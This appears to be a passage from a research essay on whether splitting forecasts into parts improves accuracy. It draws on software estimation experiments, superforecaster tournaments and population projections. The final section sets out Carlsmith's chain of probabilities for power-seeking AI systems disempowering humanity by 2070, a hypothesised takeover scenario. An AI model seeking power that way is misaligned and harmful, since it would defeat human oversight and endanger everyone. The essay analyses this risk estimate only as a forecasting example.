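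The comparison was not entirely fair to the top-down method. Teams had about 60 minutes for it and about 90 for the bottom-up method, which they also used in their normal work. Several teams that could not recall a useful project started estimating the programming work anyway, so their top-down estimates were partly decomposed.

Bottom-up teams spent 49% of their discussion on understanding the project, compared with 31% for top-down teams. Some of the gain may therefore come from reading the specification more carefully, which top-down estimators could also do. Teams often gave little visible support for their estimates of individual tasks. In one exchange, a project manager suggested 40 hours for a set of eight screens, the developer thought each would take a day or two, and they settled on 100 hours without mentioning any screen that either had built before.

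Splitting the work into tasks may not have protected Team 5 from a bad first guess either. The team began its bottom-up estimate by guessing that the smaller project would take more than 2,000 hours. Its task estimates came to 1,168 hours, which both members thought was too low, although the project actually took only 766. Jørgensen suspects that the first guess acted as an anchor.

The teams were also overconfident with both methods. They gave a minimum and a maximum for each project and were on average 86% sure that the actual hours would fall within that range, but with each method, this happened for three of the seven ranges.

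Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2014), in *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, cite the halved error as a 49% improvement in forecasts of project completion times, but the teams estimated hours of work, not finishing dates. They report that decomposition reduced error by 35% on average, a figure that combines human judgments with statistical models, including one that forecast American air travel by adding up separate forecasts for 179 airports. They also report finding no study in which following their guidelines harmed accuracy. But Jørgensen describes an earlier software study by Moløkken in which professionals who estimated bottom-up were more overoptimistic and less accurate than those who estimated top-down.

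For a project that has to work for 50 years, nobody can remember three similar ones and their results, so a holistic estimator loses the advantage that teams 3 and 7 had, and decomposition becomes more attractive. However, both projects in the experiment were of a familiar type, and the teams worked from the company's standard list of activities. A planner with no such list could leave out many more activities.

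### Forgotten tasks and listed steps

A forgotten task counts as zero hours in a project estimate, so leaving it out can only lower the total. Suppose a project has six listed tasks of 100 hours each and an unlisted one of 200 hours. Someone who estimates every listed task perfectly will predict 600 hours, but the project will take 800. An estimator who missed the unlisted task would reach the correct total only by overestimating the listed tasks by a third overall.

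That example is realistic for software. According to Jones, in *Estimating Software Costs*, quality assurance, technical writing and integration can together take more than 25% of a project's effort, but planners do not usually treat them as phases and so tend to ignore or underestimate them. A top-down estimate based on the recorded hours of past projects includes such work even if nobody remembers what it was.

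Some teams in the consultancy experiment estimated the programming hours and then added the other activities as percentages of that figure. This makes it harder to forget testing or management, but it spreads any error in the programming estimate to everything else. If programming is 40% of the work, overestimating it by 20% makes the total 8% too high when the other activities are estimated separately, but 20% too high when they are all calculated from it.

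Forgotten steps may also help explain the *planning fallacy*, people's tendency to expect to finish a task sooner than they do. In 2004 Kruger and Evans tried to reduce it by having people list what a task involved before estimating how long it would take. For example, when asked how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping, people who had first listed everyone they planned to buy gifts for gave higher estimates. Participants in such experiments do not add up times for the separate steps, so the effect comes from unpacking alone, as it did when naming causes of death raised people's probability estimates.

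Unpacking can also lower estimates. In *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas asked 152 students how long they would take to format a dictionary entry. Students whose question mentioned the quick steps of adding italics and boldface gave lower estimates than students whose question mentioned no steps. Mentioning slow steps, such as inserting phonetic symbols, produced the highest estimates, though they were not significantly higher than when no steps were mentioned.

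The position of a step mattered too. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 101 other students how long they would need to get ready for a date after going jogging. Estimates were higher when the question mentioned taking off their jogging clothes, an early step, than when it mentioned putting on the clothes they had chosen, a late one. Both groups listed about the same number of activities, but those who read about the late step allowed less time for each. In another study, mentioning steps that people would have thought of anyway made no difference.

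Other attempts have had mixed results. Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, surveyed online workers and did not find that unpacking a to-do list reduced the planning fallacy. In a conference poster, Carney (2023) reports that unpacking raises time estimates only under aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance rather than missing knowledge. Carney left the effect on actual completion times to future research.

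Higher estimates are better only if the original ones were too low. In the consultancy experiment, 10 of the 14 estimates were too high, perhaps because the projects were smaller than the company's average and the teams shifted their estimates toward what a typical project takes. Reminding those teams of further steps could have made their estimates worse.

### Letting a formula combine the parts

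A doctor assessing a patient judges individual signs and combines those judgments into an overall opinion. Psychologists have compared *mechanical combination*, in which a formula combines the judgments, with *holistic combination*, in which the expert combines them in her head.

In 1972 Hillel Einhorn published a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, all of whom had died. Three pathologists examined tissue taken at diagnosis, rated nine features that they considered relevant, and also rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. Einhorn then used the first 100 patients to fit a formula of the form

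predicted survival = constant + weight 1 × rating 1 + … + weight 9 × rating 9

When he tested such formulas on the other 93 patients, the predictions were modestly but significantly related to survival. The pathologists had noticed something useful in the tissue but had not used it well in their overall ratings.

A 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues found a similar difference in hiring and university admissions. Predictions of job performance had a correlation of 0.28 with actual performance when experts combined the information about applicants in their heads, and 0.44 when a formula combined it. If predictions and performance both follow bell curves, the experts would pick the better of two random applicants about 59% of the time and the formula 64.5% of the time.

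Armstrong and Collopy (1998), in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, reach a similar conclusion about combining whole forecasts. They cite a field study in which American states with formal procedures for combining revenue forecasts were more accurate than states that weighted them subjectively. They also describe an experiment in which people put too much weight on their own first forecast even after learning how inaccurate it had been, a bias that a formula avoids by applying the same weights every time.

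These results do not show that splitting a judgment improves it. Einhorn's pathologists rated both the nine features and the overall severity, so his study compared two ways of combining the same parts. To test splitting, he would have needed another group who rated overall severity without rating any features. The almanac experiment in *Structuring knowledge retrieval* did include a group that estimated in one step, and accuracy generally rose with the amount of structure.

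Einhorn's formula also used data on how long 100 similar patients had lived, which the pathologists' ratings may not have reflected. Part of its advantage came from those data, not from applying arithmetic consistently. Formulas do not always outperform experts. Of 15 studies Jørgensen counted that compared experts with formal models for estimating software work, five favored the experts, five favored the models and five found no difference. Many such models replace the expert's judgments, whereas Einhorn's formula relied on the pathologists' ratings.

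### When there are no outcomes to fit

A planner who rates a transit system on nine features cannot learn how much weight to give each one when predicting the system's value in 50 years, because nobody has observed that outcome yet. Outcomes from older systems may not help much. Similarly, Hodgkin's disease has become far more treatable, so weights based on patients who all died of it would be a poor guide to survival today.

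The planner could still use equal weights, which Armstrong and Collopy recommend as a starting point for combining forecasts. But forecasts of the same quantity all have the same units, and a higher number always means more of that quantity. With nine features, she must decide which to include and whether more of each is good or bad, and she has no outcomes to check those decisions against.

Another possibility is *judgmental bootstrapping*, which fits the formula to an expert's own past judgments and then uses it in place of the expert. It needs no data on actual outcomes, and it removes the inconsistency of judging the same case differently on different days. The 2014 review by Armstrong and colleagues lists 11 comparisons in its favor, but only one gives the size of the gain, a 6% reduction in error. If the expert consistently gives too much weight to construction costs and too little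 to maintenance, the formula will do the same.

Some formulas don't need to be fitted to data. A project's cost is by definition the sum of the costs of its parts, and the conditional formula for the chance of a picnic follows from the rules of probability. These formulas are as valid for 2080 as for next week, but a planner still has to supply the numbers and a complete list of parts.

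## Forecasting tournaments and the practice of superforecasters

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for events such as elections and missile tests, and the organizers score them once the outcomes are known. The best-studied tournament ran from 2011 to 2015 and was sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the American intelligence community. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, won it. The project's best forecasters, known as superforecasters, recommend decomposition, and its advocates often cite them. The project ran randomized experiments on training and teamwork, but never on decomposition itself.

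### The tournament

Five university groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years, which had 199 scored questions. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Most questions had two possible answers, while others had three to five or required forecasts under different conditions. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most, and forecasters could revise their answers until a question closed.

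The project used the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, on which someone who always says 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.50. It averaged scores over the days a question was open, so being right early improved a forecaster's score. Forecasters chose their own questions and could look skilled by picking easy ones, so the researchers also calculated standardized scores, which compare each forecaster with others on the same question.

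### What improved accuracy

The researchers randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. After the first year, they put the top 2% (60 people) into five elite teams. The table shows average Brier scores in the second year for questions open for at least a month, grouped by when people made the forecast.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
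| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week, untrained people working alone did little better than someone who always said 50%. Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as the untrained people were in the last week, when news had often made the outcome much clearer.

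Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, used data from all four years to put the effects on a common scale. Training improved standardized scores by 0.09, teamwork by 0.18, and being a superforecaster by a further 0.23. The last figure combines the talent of the people selected with the benefits of working in an elite team, so it is not the effect of a randomized treatment.

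Luck explains little of the superforecasters' lead. Lucky forecasters should fall back toward the average the next year, but *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that the superforecasters did not, two years in a row. A later Norwegian tournament, described in Paal's *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making*, suggests that elite teams are not essential. It had 240 questions with an average horizon of 521 days, and its best forecasters received no training and did not work in elite teams. Their average standardized score was −0.36, compared with −0.37 for the American superforecasters' first forecasts (lower is better). But these scores only compare people with others in the same tournament, so they do not show that the two groups were equally accurate.

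Aggregation, or combining many people's forecasts, brought a further gain. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) lists it among the four methods that let the project beat a simple average of the crowd, along with training, incentives for rigorous thinking in teams and markets, and elite teams. The project's algorithm gave more weight to people with good records and moved the combined forecast away from 50%. Suppose four forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a different, independent clue that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with all four clues should say 97%. According to Paal, the best combined forecasts from superforecaster teams beat the combined forecast of everyone in the project by about 10%.

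In that example, the forecasters divide up the evidence, but each still answers the whole question. An organizer can therefore benefit from having many helpers without giving them separate subquestions. In a fair test, decomposition has to outperform this approach.

### What the training taught

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, analyzed the training's effect over all four years on people who worked alone. The training took less than an hour and reduced the average Brier score by between 6% and 12%, depending on the year. In the first year, the score fell from 0.42 to 0.38. Trained forecasters reported working 3.7 hours a week in the fourth year, compared with 4.1 for the untrained, so longer hours do not explain the result.

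From the third year, the training taught ten principles under the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. Six were about reasoning:

- use comparison classes
- hunt for information
- adjust and update forecasts
- use mathematical and statistical models
- conduct post-mortems
- select the right questions

The other four were about politics: know the power players, know the norms of institutions, consider other perspectives, and allow for wildcards. Decomposition was not one of the ten. A *comparison class* is a set of similar past cases, and its *base rate* is the share of those cases in which the event happened.

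In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to say which principles they had used in each explanation. Chang and colleagues found that comparison classes were the only principle significantly associated with better accuracy. The average Brier score was 0.17 for explanations that used them and 0.49 for those from untrained forecasters. Part of this difference may arise because people use comparison classes mostly on questions where history gives a clear answer. Explanations tagged as post-mortems scored 1.04, probably because people usually write a post-mortem after a bad miss. There was no box for decomposition, so these data cannot show whether it was correlated with accuracy.

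The project came closest to testing decomposition with the scenario training it gave some people in the first year. The training taught them to imagine more possible futures, make the probabilities of competing outcomes add up to 100%, and use decision trees, which lay out a conditional decomposition by branching at each uncertain event. Mellers and colleagues found that scenario training improved accuracy, but less than training in probability did. Chang and colleagues, who counted only people who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions, found the two about equal. Neither result isolates the effect of decision trees, because they were taught along with so much other advice.

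Mellers and colleagues list decomposition among the promising ways to improve probability judgments. They cite *Fault Trees*, the 1978 study of the car that fails to start, but that study did not show that decomposition improves accuracy.

### Fermi-izing a question

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner recommend "Fermi-izing" hard questions, a term named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The forecaster asks what would have to be true for the answer to be yes, separates what she can look up from what she must guess, and makes each guess explicit. The aim, in Tetlock's words, is to "flush ignorance into the open," a line quoted in Good Judgment's *Inside a Superforecaster's Toolbox*.

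One of the book's examples comes from January 2015, shortly after the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The question was whether Islamist militants would carry out an attack in any of several western European countries by 31 March. Many people would have started from the news. A superforecaster named David Rogg started from a list of past attacks and worked as follows:

1. He counted six attacks in those countries over the previous five years, a base rate of 1.2 a year.
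2. He dropped the earliest years because they came before the rise of the Islamic State, which raised the rate to 1.5.
3. He thought that this was still too low given the group's recruitment and threats, but that tighter security would prevent some attacks. Weighing these against each other, he raised the rate by a fifth, to 1.8.
4. With 69 days left, he multiplied 1.8 by 69/365, got 0.34, and forecast 34%.

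The first step introduces the base rate. The second is partly a holistic judgment, since the forecaster has to decide which years are still relevant. The third is a holistic adjustment, because Rogg did not separately estimate how many attacks the Islamic State would add or how many the police would stop.

The last step contains a small recomposition error. Multiplying a yearly rate by a fraction of a year gives the expected number of attacks, which is higher than the chance of at least one because there could be several. If attacks happen independently at a constant rate, the correct formula is

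P(at least one attack) = 1 − e^(−expected number of attacks)

| Attacks per year | Expected in 69 days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.23 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 0.28 | 25% |
| 1.8 | 0.34 | 29% |

The error adds five percentage points to the forecast. The base rate is a larger source of uncertainty, because a count as small as six could easily have been four or eight by chance, which would put the first row anywhere from 14% to 26%. Readers can find both problems only because Rogg listed his steps instead of just giving 34%.

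Rogg's calculation combined a count he could look up, a period he knew exactly, and a modest adjustment, whereas the chains in the debate over the multiple-stage fallacy contain six or more guessed probabilities. Splitting a question as Rogg did limits error because it leaves little to guess. This is rarely possible for a question about 2080. There may be no list of similar cases, and the equivalent of Rogg's 20% adjustment might have to cover half a century of change.

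Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, recommends a simpler method: break the question into subquestions, estimate each one independently, and recombine the estimates. Estimating the parts independently is risky if it means ignoring how they affect one another, the mistake Yudkowsky criticized in Silver's forecast about Trump.

### What accurate forecasters write and do

Karvetski and colleagues looked for differences between the written explanations of good and bad forecasters. They trained a program to recognize comparison classes from words such as "year", "average" and "past". A second program measured *dialectical complexity*, which is high when a writer weighs conflicting views and low when every argument points the same way. They compared these measures with accuracy in two datasets.

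Among 485 paid online workers in a 2019 tournament, the use of comparison classes in explanations had a correlation of 0.18 with accuracy, and dialectical complexity had a correlation of 0.20. In the Good Judgment Project, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.28. In both samples, these features predicted accuracy better than the length of the explanation did. Forecasters who wrote more about the past also tended to be more accurate, while those who wrote more about the future tended to be less accurate. But a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between forecasters.

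Karvetski and colleagues did not measure decomposition. Their comparison-class measure may have partly captured it, since an explanation like Rogg's contains many of the words the program looked for. The reported correlations don't show whether Rogg would have done as well by finding the base rate and then making a single overall judgment.

The study also gives a reason not to rely on forecasters' own accounts of their methods. In the project's fourth year, accuracy had a correlation of 0.33 with the program's measure of comparison-class use, but only 0.15 with the boxes forecasters ticked to report that use. The two measures agreed poorly, at 0.29. If forecasters report their use of comparison classes this unreliably, superforecasters who credit decomposition with their success may be wrong about that too.

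In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analyzed more than 400,000 predictions from a four-year tournament and found that accurate forecasters tended to revise their estimates often and by small amounts. They distinguished how often people updated, how far they moved, and how often they confirmed an old forecast instead of changing it. People who tended to change their forecasts instead of confirming them also improved more over time. Scientific American reports that randomly assigned training led people to update in smaller, more frequent steps and made them more accurate. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the training also taught other things.

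Someone who has to judge a 50-year plan before it starts can't benefit from frequent updating, so the most relevant results are the first-week scores, before much news has arrived. Superforecasters already had a clear lead in those scores, though on questions that usually closed within months.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *The Making of a Top Forecaster* describes interviews with leading forecasters, who shared two main techniques. They started from a base rate or historical trend before adjusting for the case at hand, and they updated their forecasts often and gradually. Starting from a base rate divides the question into a typical case and a correction, but it requires no formula or list of subquestions. If this is most of what people mean by decomposition, the evidence for it is fairly good, though the evidence for splitting a question into more parts is much weaker.

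### Whether decomposition deserves the credit

Superforecasters differ from other people in many ways that could explain their accuracy. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) found that accuracy in the tournament was associated with cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training, teamwork, time spent deliberating and frequent updating. Clever, motivated people are more likely to read about Fermi estimates and try them, but they would probably forecast well even without them.

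The best forecasters put in more effort. In the fourth year of the project, superforecasters' explanations averaged 83 words, compared with 28 for untrained people working alone. In the Norwegian tournament, the best forecasters averaged 1.83 minutes per question, compared with 1.32 for all participants. Paal doubts that such short times include research, so the real gap may be larger.

Decomposition may contribute nothing to superforecasters' accuracy, or may even reduce it slightly, with their talent and hard work more than making up for the loss. Atanasov (2023) summarizes evidence that a crowd's accuracy may depend more on its forecasters' skill than on how an organizer collects or combines their forecasts. An organization could therefore copy the superforecasters' worksheets and gain very little of their accuracy.

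The best reply is that decomposition improves the forecaster's research, whether or not it improves the calculation. Rogg had to find out how often attacks happened because his method needed a rate. Someone who answers in one step can skip that search without noticing. Writing down 1.8 attacks a year also lets a teammate see the assumption and challenge it. On this view, a forecaster could discard the calculated answer, make an overall judgment instead, and still benefit from having split the question. Ability and effort would then be part of how decomposition works, since a lazy forecaster can fill in the parts without looking anything up.

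This is plausible, but other instructions might have the same effect. The project's training, which told people to look for information and find comparison classes, improved accuracy even though decomposition was not among its principles. Teammates also question assumptions. Splitting an estimate may also help by reducing the random scatter in people's judgments, as it did in the general-knowledge experiments by Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, which summarizes a 2021 analysis co-written by Tetlock, reports that most known improvements in forecasting come from reducing such noise. But averaging several holistic forecasts also reduces noise and takes less work.

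### A test that would separate the explanations

An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning forecasters to methods, question by question. Everyone would get the same time and access to the same sources, and would use one of three methods:

- **Research only:** research the question freely, then give one probability.
- **Research by parts:** list what the answer depends on and research each item, then give one probability without estimating the parts.
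- **Full decomposition:** make and research the same kind of list, estimate each part, and calculate the answer by formula.

Random assignment would remove differences in ability and motivation. If research by parts beat research only, that would support the claim that splitting helps by directing search and exposing assumptions. If full decomposition then beat research by parts, that would suggest that the part estimates and the formula also help. Participants using full decomposition could also record a final holistic judgment after seeing the calculated answer, which would show whether their judgment is more or less accurate than the calculation. Averaging several people's research-only forecasts would provide the comparison with a crowd, as long as the total hours were equal.

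The experiment would have to be large. The project's training improved first-year scores by 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 2, or 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 1. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, the experiment would need about 2,450 forecasts for each method. This assumes that single forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.25, as in the earlier discussion of niplav's proposal, and that they are independent. Three hundred people answering 25 questions each would supply enough forecasts for all three methods. The project had 943 people making such forecasts in its second year, not counting those in prediction markets. A tournament of that size could have run the test at little extra cost.

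No published experiment from 2024 to 2026 appears to have made this comparison with people forecasting world events. The 2026 study by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues used quantities that can be looked up. Other recent work uses language models as forecasters or builds conditional trees for the kind of long-run risks covered by the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

The organizers could also vary the horizon, with some questions closing in three months and others in three years. If the advantage of full decomposition shrank as the horizon grew, that would be a reason to be cautious about using it for 2080 forecasts. A steady advantage would be encouraging, but applying it to 2080 would still require extrapolating from three years to more than fifty.

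## Estimates that reach decades ahead

Population forecasts are the clearest test of whether decomposition improves estimates made decades ahead. Demographers published many of them long enough ago that they can be checked against later censuses. Some demographers extend the past total, while others forecast births, deaths and migration separately and combine them, so the two methods can be compared.

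Laboratory studies compared decomposed estimates with people's holistic guesses. Here the comparison is with a one-step forecast from a formula applied to past totals, which is harder to improve on.

### Totals and their parts

Linear extrapolation assumes that a population will keep growing by the same number of people each year. If a state grew from 4 million to 4.5 million over the last ten years, linear extrapolation gives 5.5 million twenty years from now. Exponential extrapolation assumes the same percentage growth instead, which gives 5.7 million.

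The *cohort-component method*, which most demographers use, takes more work:

1. Divide the population into groups by age and sex.
2. Apply a death rate to each group to find how many survive into the next one.
3. Multiply the number of women of childbearing age by birth rates to get the number of babies.
4. Add or subtract migrants at each age.
5. Repeat until the target year, then add up the groups.

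The resulting decomposed estimate uses both multiplication and addition. It also accounts for people's ages, which the simple formulas ignore. Age matters because a state with many 25-year-olds will have more births than a state of mostly retirees.

*Evaluating the forecast accuracy and bias of alternative population projections for states* (Smith and Sincich, 1992) compared eight methods of projecting the populations of American states. The projections started in five periods between 1955 and the early 1980s. For the cohort-component method, it used projections that the Census Bureau had published. The table gives the average error, ignoring direction, for five of the eight methods.

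| Method | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3.5% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 11.3% |
| Exponential | 3.9% | 7.0% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| Constant share of national growth | 3.6% | 6.0% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| Census Bureau (cohort-component) | 3.7% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| Bureau of Economic Analysis (migration tied to jobs) | 4.0% | 6.5% | 9.1% | 12.8% |

The Census Bureau's detailed projections were about as accurate as a straight line. The 20-year averages cover slightly different periods because the bureau's 1955 projections extended only 15 years. When the 20-year period starting in 1955 is left out for both methods, the average error is 10.9% for the straight line and 12.5% for the bureau. Smith and Sincich tested the differences among methods for each combination of starting and target year and found a significant difference in only two. In both, the less accurate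 method was a Census Bureau series.

The straight-line projections benefited somewhat from hindsight. Smith and Sincich based them on ten years of past data because their own earlier study had found that ten years was generally enough for the best accuracy. A planner in 1955 did not have that study, and she also had to choose between a straight line and constant percentage growth. Her projections for 1975 would have been off by an average of 12% with a straight line and 23% with constant percentage growth. Constant percentage growth compounds any error in the growth rate, and its 20-year projections were on average 7.8% too high. The Census Bureau also faced difficult choices, and it published several series for most periods without naming one as its forecast, but the choice of series made little difference. The four series that started in 1955 had average errors between 6.8% and 7.8% after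 15 years.

Smith and Sincich think the parts are as hard to forecast as the total. Knowing how many people of each age live in a state helps, but having to predict its birth, death and migration rates cancels the advantage. In MacGregor and Armstrong's work on almanac questions, breaking up an estimate helps only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. State populations don't seem to meet that condition.

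### How far the population result generalizes

Other demographers have found similar results. In *Further thoughts on simplicity and complexity in population projection models*, Smith (1997) counted six studies in which complex methods forecast total population no better than simple ones, and one in which they did better. In one of the six, Stoto found that assuming constant percentage growth produced errors equal to or smaller than those of United Nations projections for 24 world regions over five and ten years.

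The exception is a 1981 study by Nathan Keyfitz, which found that United Nations projections from the late 1950s were more accurate than extending each country's growth rate from 1950 to 1955. But much of the advantage disappeared when Keyfitz instead extended the projected growth rate for 1955 to 1960. This suggests that the demographers' main contribution was a better estimate of how fast each population was growing at the start, which a one-step forecaster can also use.

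Beaumont and Isserman argued in 1987 that there was too little evidence for a general conclusion, and Dennis Ahlburg took the same view in 1995. Smith disagrees, though the most comprehensive study he counts is one he wrote with Sincich. He limits his conclusion to horizons of 5 to 20 years because hardly anyone had tested longer ones.

Researchers have found similar results elsewhere. Green and Armstrong (2015) reviewed 97 comparisons of simple and complex forecasting methods in 32 papers. None of the papers showed, on balance, that complexity improved accuracy. In the 25 papers that gave numbers, complexity increased error by 27% on average.

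This may be compatible with the 35% average reduction in error that Armstrong and colleagues credit to decomposition in their review, which J. Scott Armstrong also worked on, because a decomposition need not be complex. Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can easily understand it, and the piano-tuner calculation would meet that test. The horizons also differ. The air travel forecasts that Armstrong and colleagues cite were for 1 to 12 months ahead, and those that separated out seasonal patterns were for up to 18 months ahead. Neither result is much evidence about a 20-year forecast.

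### What the age groups add

A town that has to build schools needs to know how many children it will have. Projecting its total population along a straight line doesn't give that number, but the cohort-component method does. The method can be very accurate for some ages. Everyone who will be 45 in twenty years is already 25, so demographers only have to estimate how many will die or move.

Smith and Tayman's *An Evaluation of Population Projections by Age* checked the Census Bureau's national projections against later censuses. In the table, a plus sign means the projection was too high. The last column gives the average size of the errors for eight age groups, regardless of direction.

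| Published | Target year | Under 5 | 45 to 54 | 65 and over | Total population | Average age group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1980 | +83.6% | −0.8% | −4.8% | +10.9% | 17.7% |
| 1972 | 1980 | +22.4% | −1.5% | −6.4% | −0.6% | 5.2% |
| 1972 | 1990 | +18.9% | −2.3% | −11.1% | +1.1% | 8.4% |
| 1972 | 2000 | +11.1% | −4.9% | −17.3% | −2.4% | 9.6% |
| 1983 | 2000 | −8.1% | −1.6% | +0.1% | −5.0% | 5.0% |

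The 1962 projection for 1980 overestimated the number of children under 5 by 84% and the number aged 5 to 14 by 44%. Its estimates for every older group were within 5%. The older groups were easier to project because most of the people in them had already been born, while the number of children depended on birth rates that were changing quickly.

The 1972 projection for 2000 missed the total population by only 2.4% because it predicted too many young people and too few old ones, and these errors nearly canceled. Someone who checked only the total might have trusted the method, even though it would have led a pension planner to expect 17% too few old people.

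This kind of luck makes it hard to judge a decomposed forecast by its final number. Scoring the parts as well gives more chances to catch a mistake.

The *Hamilton-Perry method* also projects age groups, but with much less splitting. It compares two censuses instead of using separate rates for births, deaths and migration. If a county had 10,000 people aged 20 to 24 in 1980 and 11,000 aged 30 to 34 in 1990, that group grew by a tenth. If the county had 9,000 people aged 20 to 24 in 1990, the method predicts 9,900 aged 30 to 34 in 2000. For children under 10, it uses the ratio of children to women.

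Smith and Tayman compared this shortcut with the full method. In 20-year projections for states, the shortcut's average error across age groups was 10.7%, compared with 12.6% for the Census Bureau's projections. For Florida counties, it was 15.4%, compared with 15.2% for the state university's projections. The errors were just as close in ten-year projections. Splitting the population by age therefore provided useful detail, but splitting each group's growth into deaths and migration did not clearly improve accuracy. However, Smith and Tayman scaled the shortcut's results to match separate forecasts of the total population. For states, those totals were averages of five simple extrapolations, so the shortcut also benefited from combining forecasts.

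In an earlier comparison, published in 1995, Long found the full method much more accurate for two age groups than extending each group's own growth rate. Smith objected that Long had calculated those growth rates from a single year of data. The extrapolation also followed age groups instead of people as they aged, so a large class of 15-year-olds would have led to a forecast of even more 15-year-olds later.

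### Adding up the world

In 1958 the United Nations projected that the world would have 6.28 billion people in 2000. According to the National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), the best estimate at the end of the century was 6.06 billion, so the projection was only 3.6% too high after 42 years. Projections for single countries were much worse, with an average error of 4.8% after five years and 17% after thirty.

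The world figure is a sum of country projections, and some of the difference comes from overestimates canceling underestimates. Migration also cancels out in the world total, because everyone who leaves one country arrives in another. This matters a great deal because demographers correctly predicted even the direction of net migration only 60% of the time.

The errors only partly cancelled out. In a 1972 set of projections for 2000, country errors averaged 18% when the National Research Council ignored their direction and 8% when it let high and low errors offset each other. If the errors in 100 countries had been independent, only about 2% would typically have remained, so the countries shared most of the 8% error. Birth rates fell faster than demographers expected in several countries, and all of the United Nations projections for the world in 2000 were too high.

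The small error for the world total may not be due to splitting the forecast into parts, because large populations are easier to predict. In 20-year projections, the average error was 19% for countries with fewer than a million people and 4% for those with more than 100 million. A one-step forecast of the world total might have done just as well. The National Research Council considers this unlikely but says that nobody has the data to check, because the agencies do not normally make both kinds of forecast at the same time.

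Demographers did learn where their errors came from by breaking projections into parts. In short projections, most of the error came from wrong estimates of the starting population. In 30-year projections, wrong birth, death and migration rates accounted for more than five times as much of the variation in error as wrong starting populations did. Wrong birth rates mattered three to four times as much as wrong death rates. An agency that wants better 30-year forecasts should therefore study fertility before mortality, a priority it could not have learned by checking totals alone.

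### How well people judge the distant future

Demographers have censuses to work from, and populations change slowly. There is much less evidence on how well people forecast politics or technology over decades, and most of it is about who forecasts well rather than which method they should use.

Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored probabilities that experts had given in 1988 and 1997. The questions asked about changes over 5, 10 and 25 years, such as whether a country would acquire nuclear weapons or its borders would move. They chose subjects that change slowly to give long-range forecasters a fair chance. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts reached further ahead on subjects where specialists had no advantage in the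 shorter forecasts.

In the more recent Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (2022), 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast the risk of catastrophes from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics by the end of the century. They had an incentive to persuade one another. They also answered questions about the near future, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on 38 of these questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But both groups expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology.

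Averaging the two groups' forecasts would not have removed those shared errors. The 38 questions also covered at most three years, so good scores on them do not show that the same people can forecast as far ahead as 2100.

Neither study compared decomposed forecasts with holistic ones. The 25-year forecasts would have allowed that comparison if some of the experts had also estimated the parts. A tournament organizer could collect both kinds of forecast today for scoring in 2050.

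### Carlsmith's six premises

Until the date a long-run estimate refers to arrives, researchers can only check whether people's estimates agree with each other. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known example of a long-run estimate built from a chain of conditional probabilities. In it, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated how likely it was that by 2070 AI systems would take power from humanity and cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

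| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, acts on its plans and understands how to gain power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that does not seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
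| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the answer to 5% and later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the inputs can shift the answer that much. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8%.

Carlsmith conditions each probability on the earlier premises, which avoids the first mistake in the multiple-stage fallacy. He could still have missed catastrophes that don't require every premise, or chosen probabilities too close to 50%.

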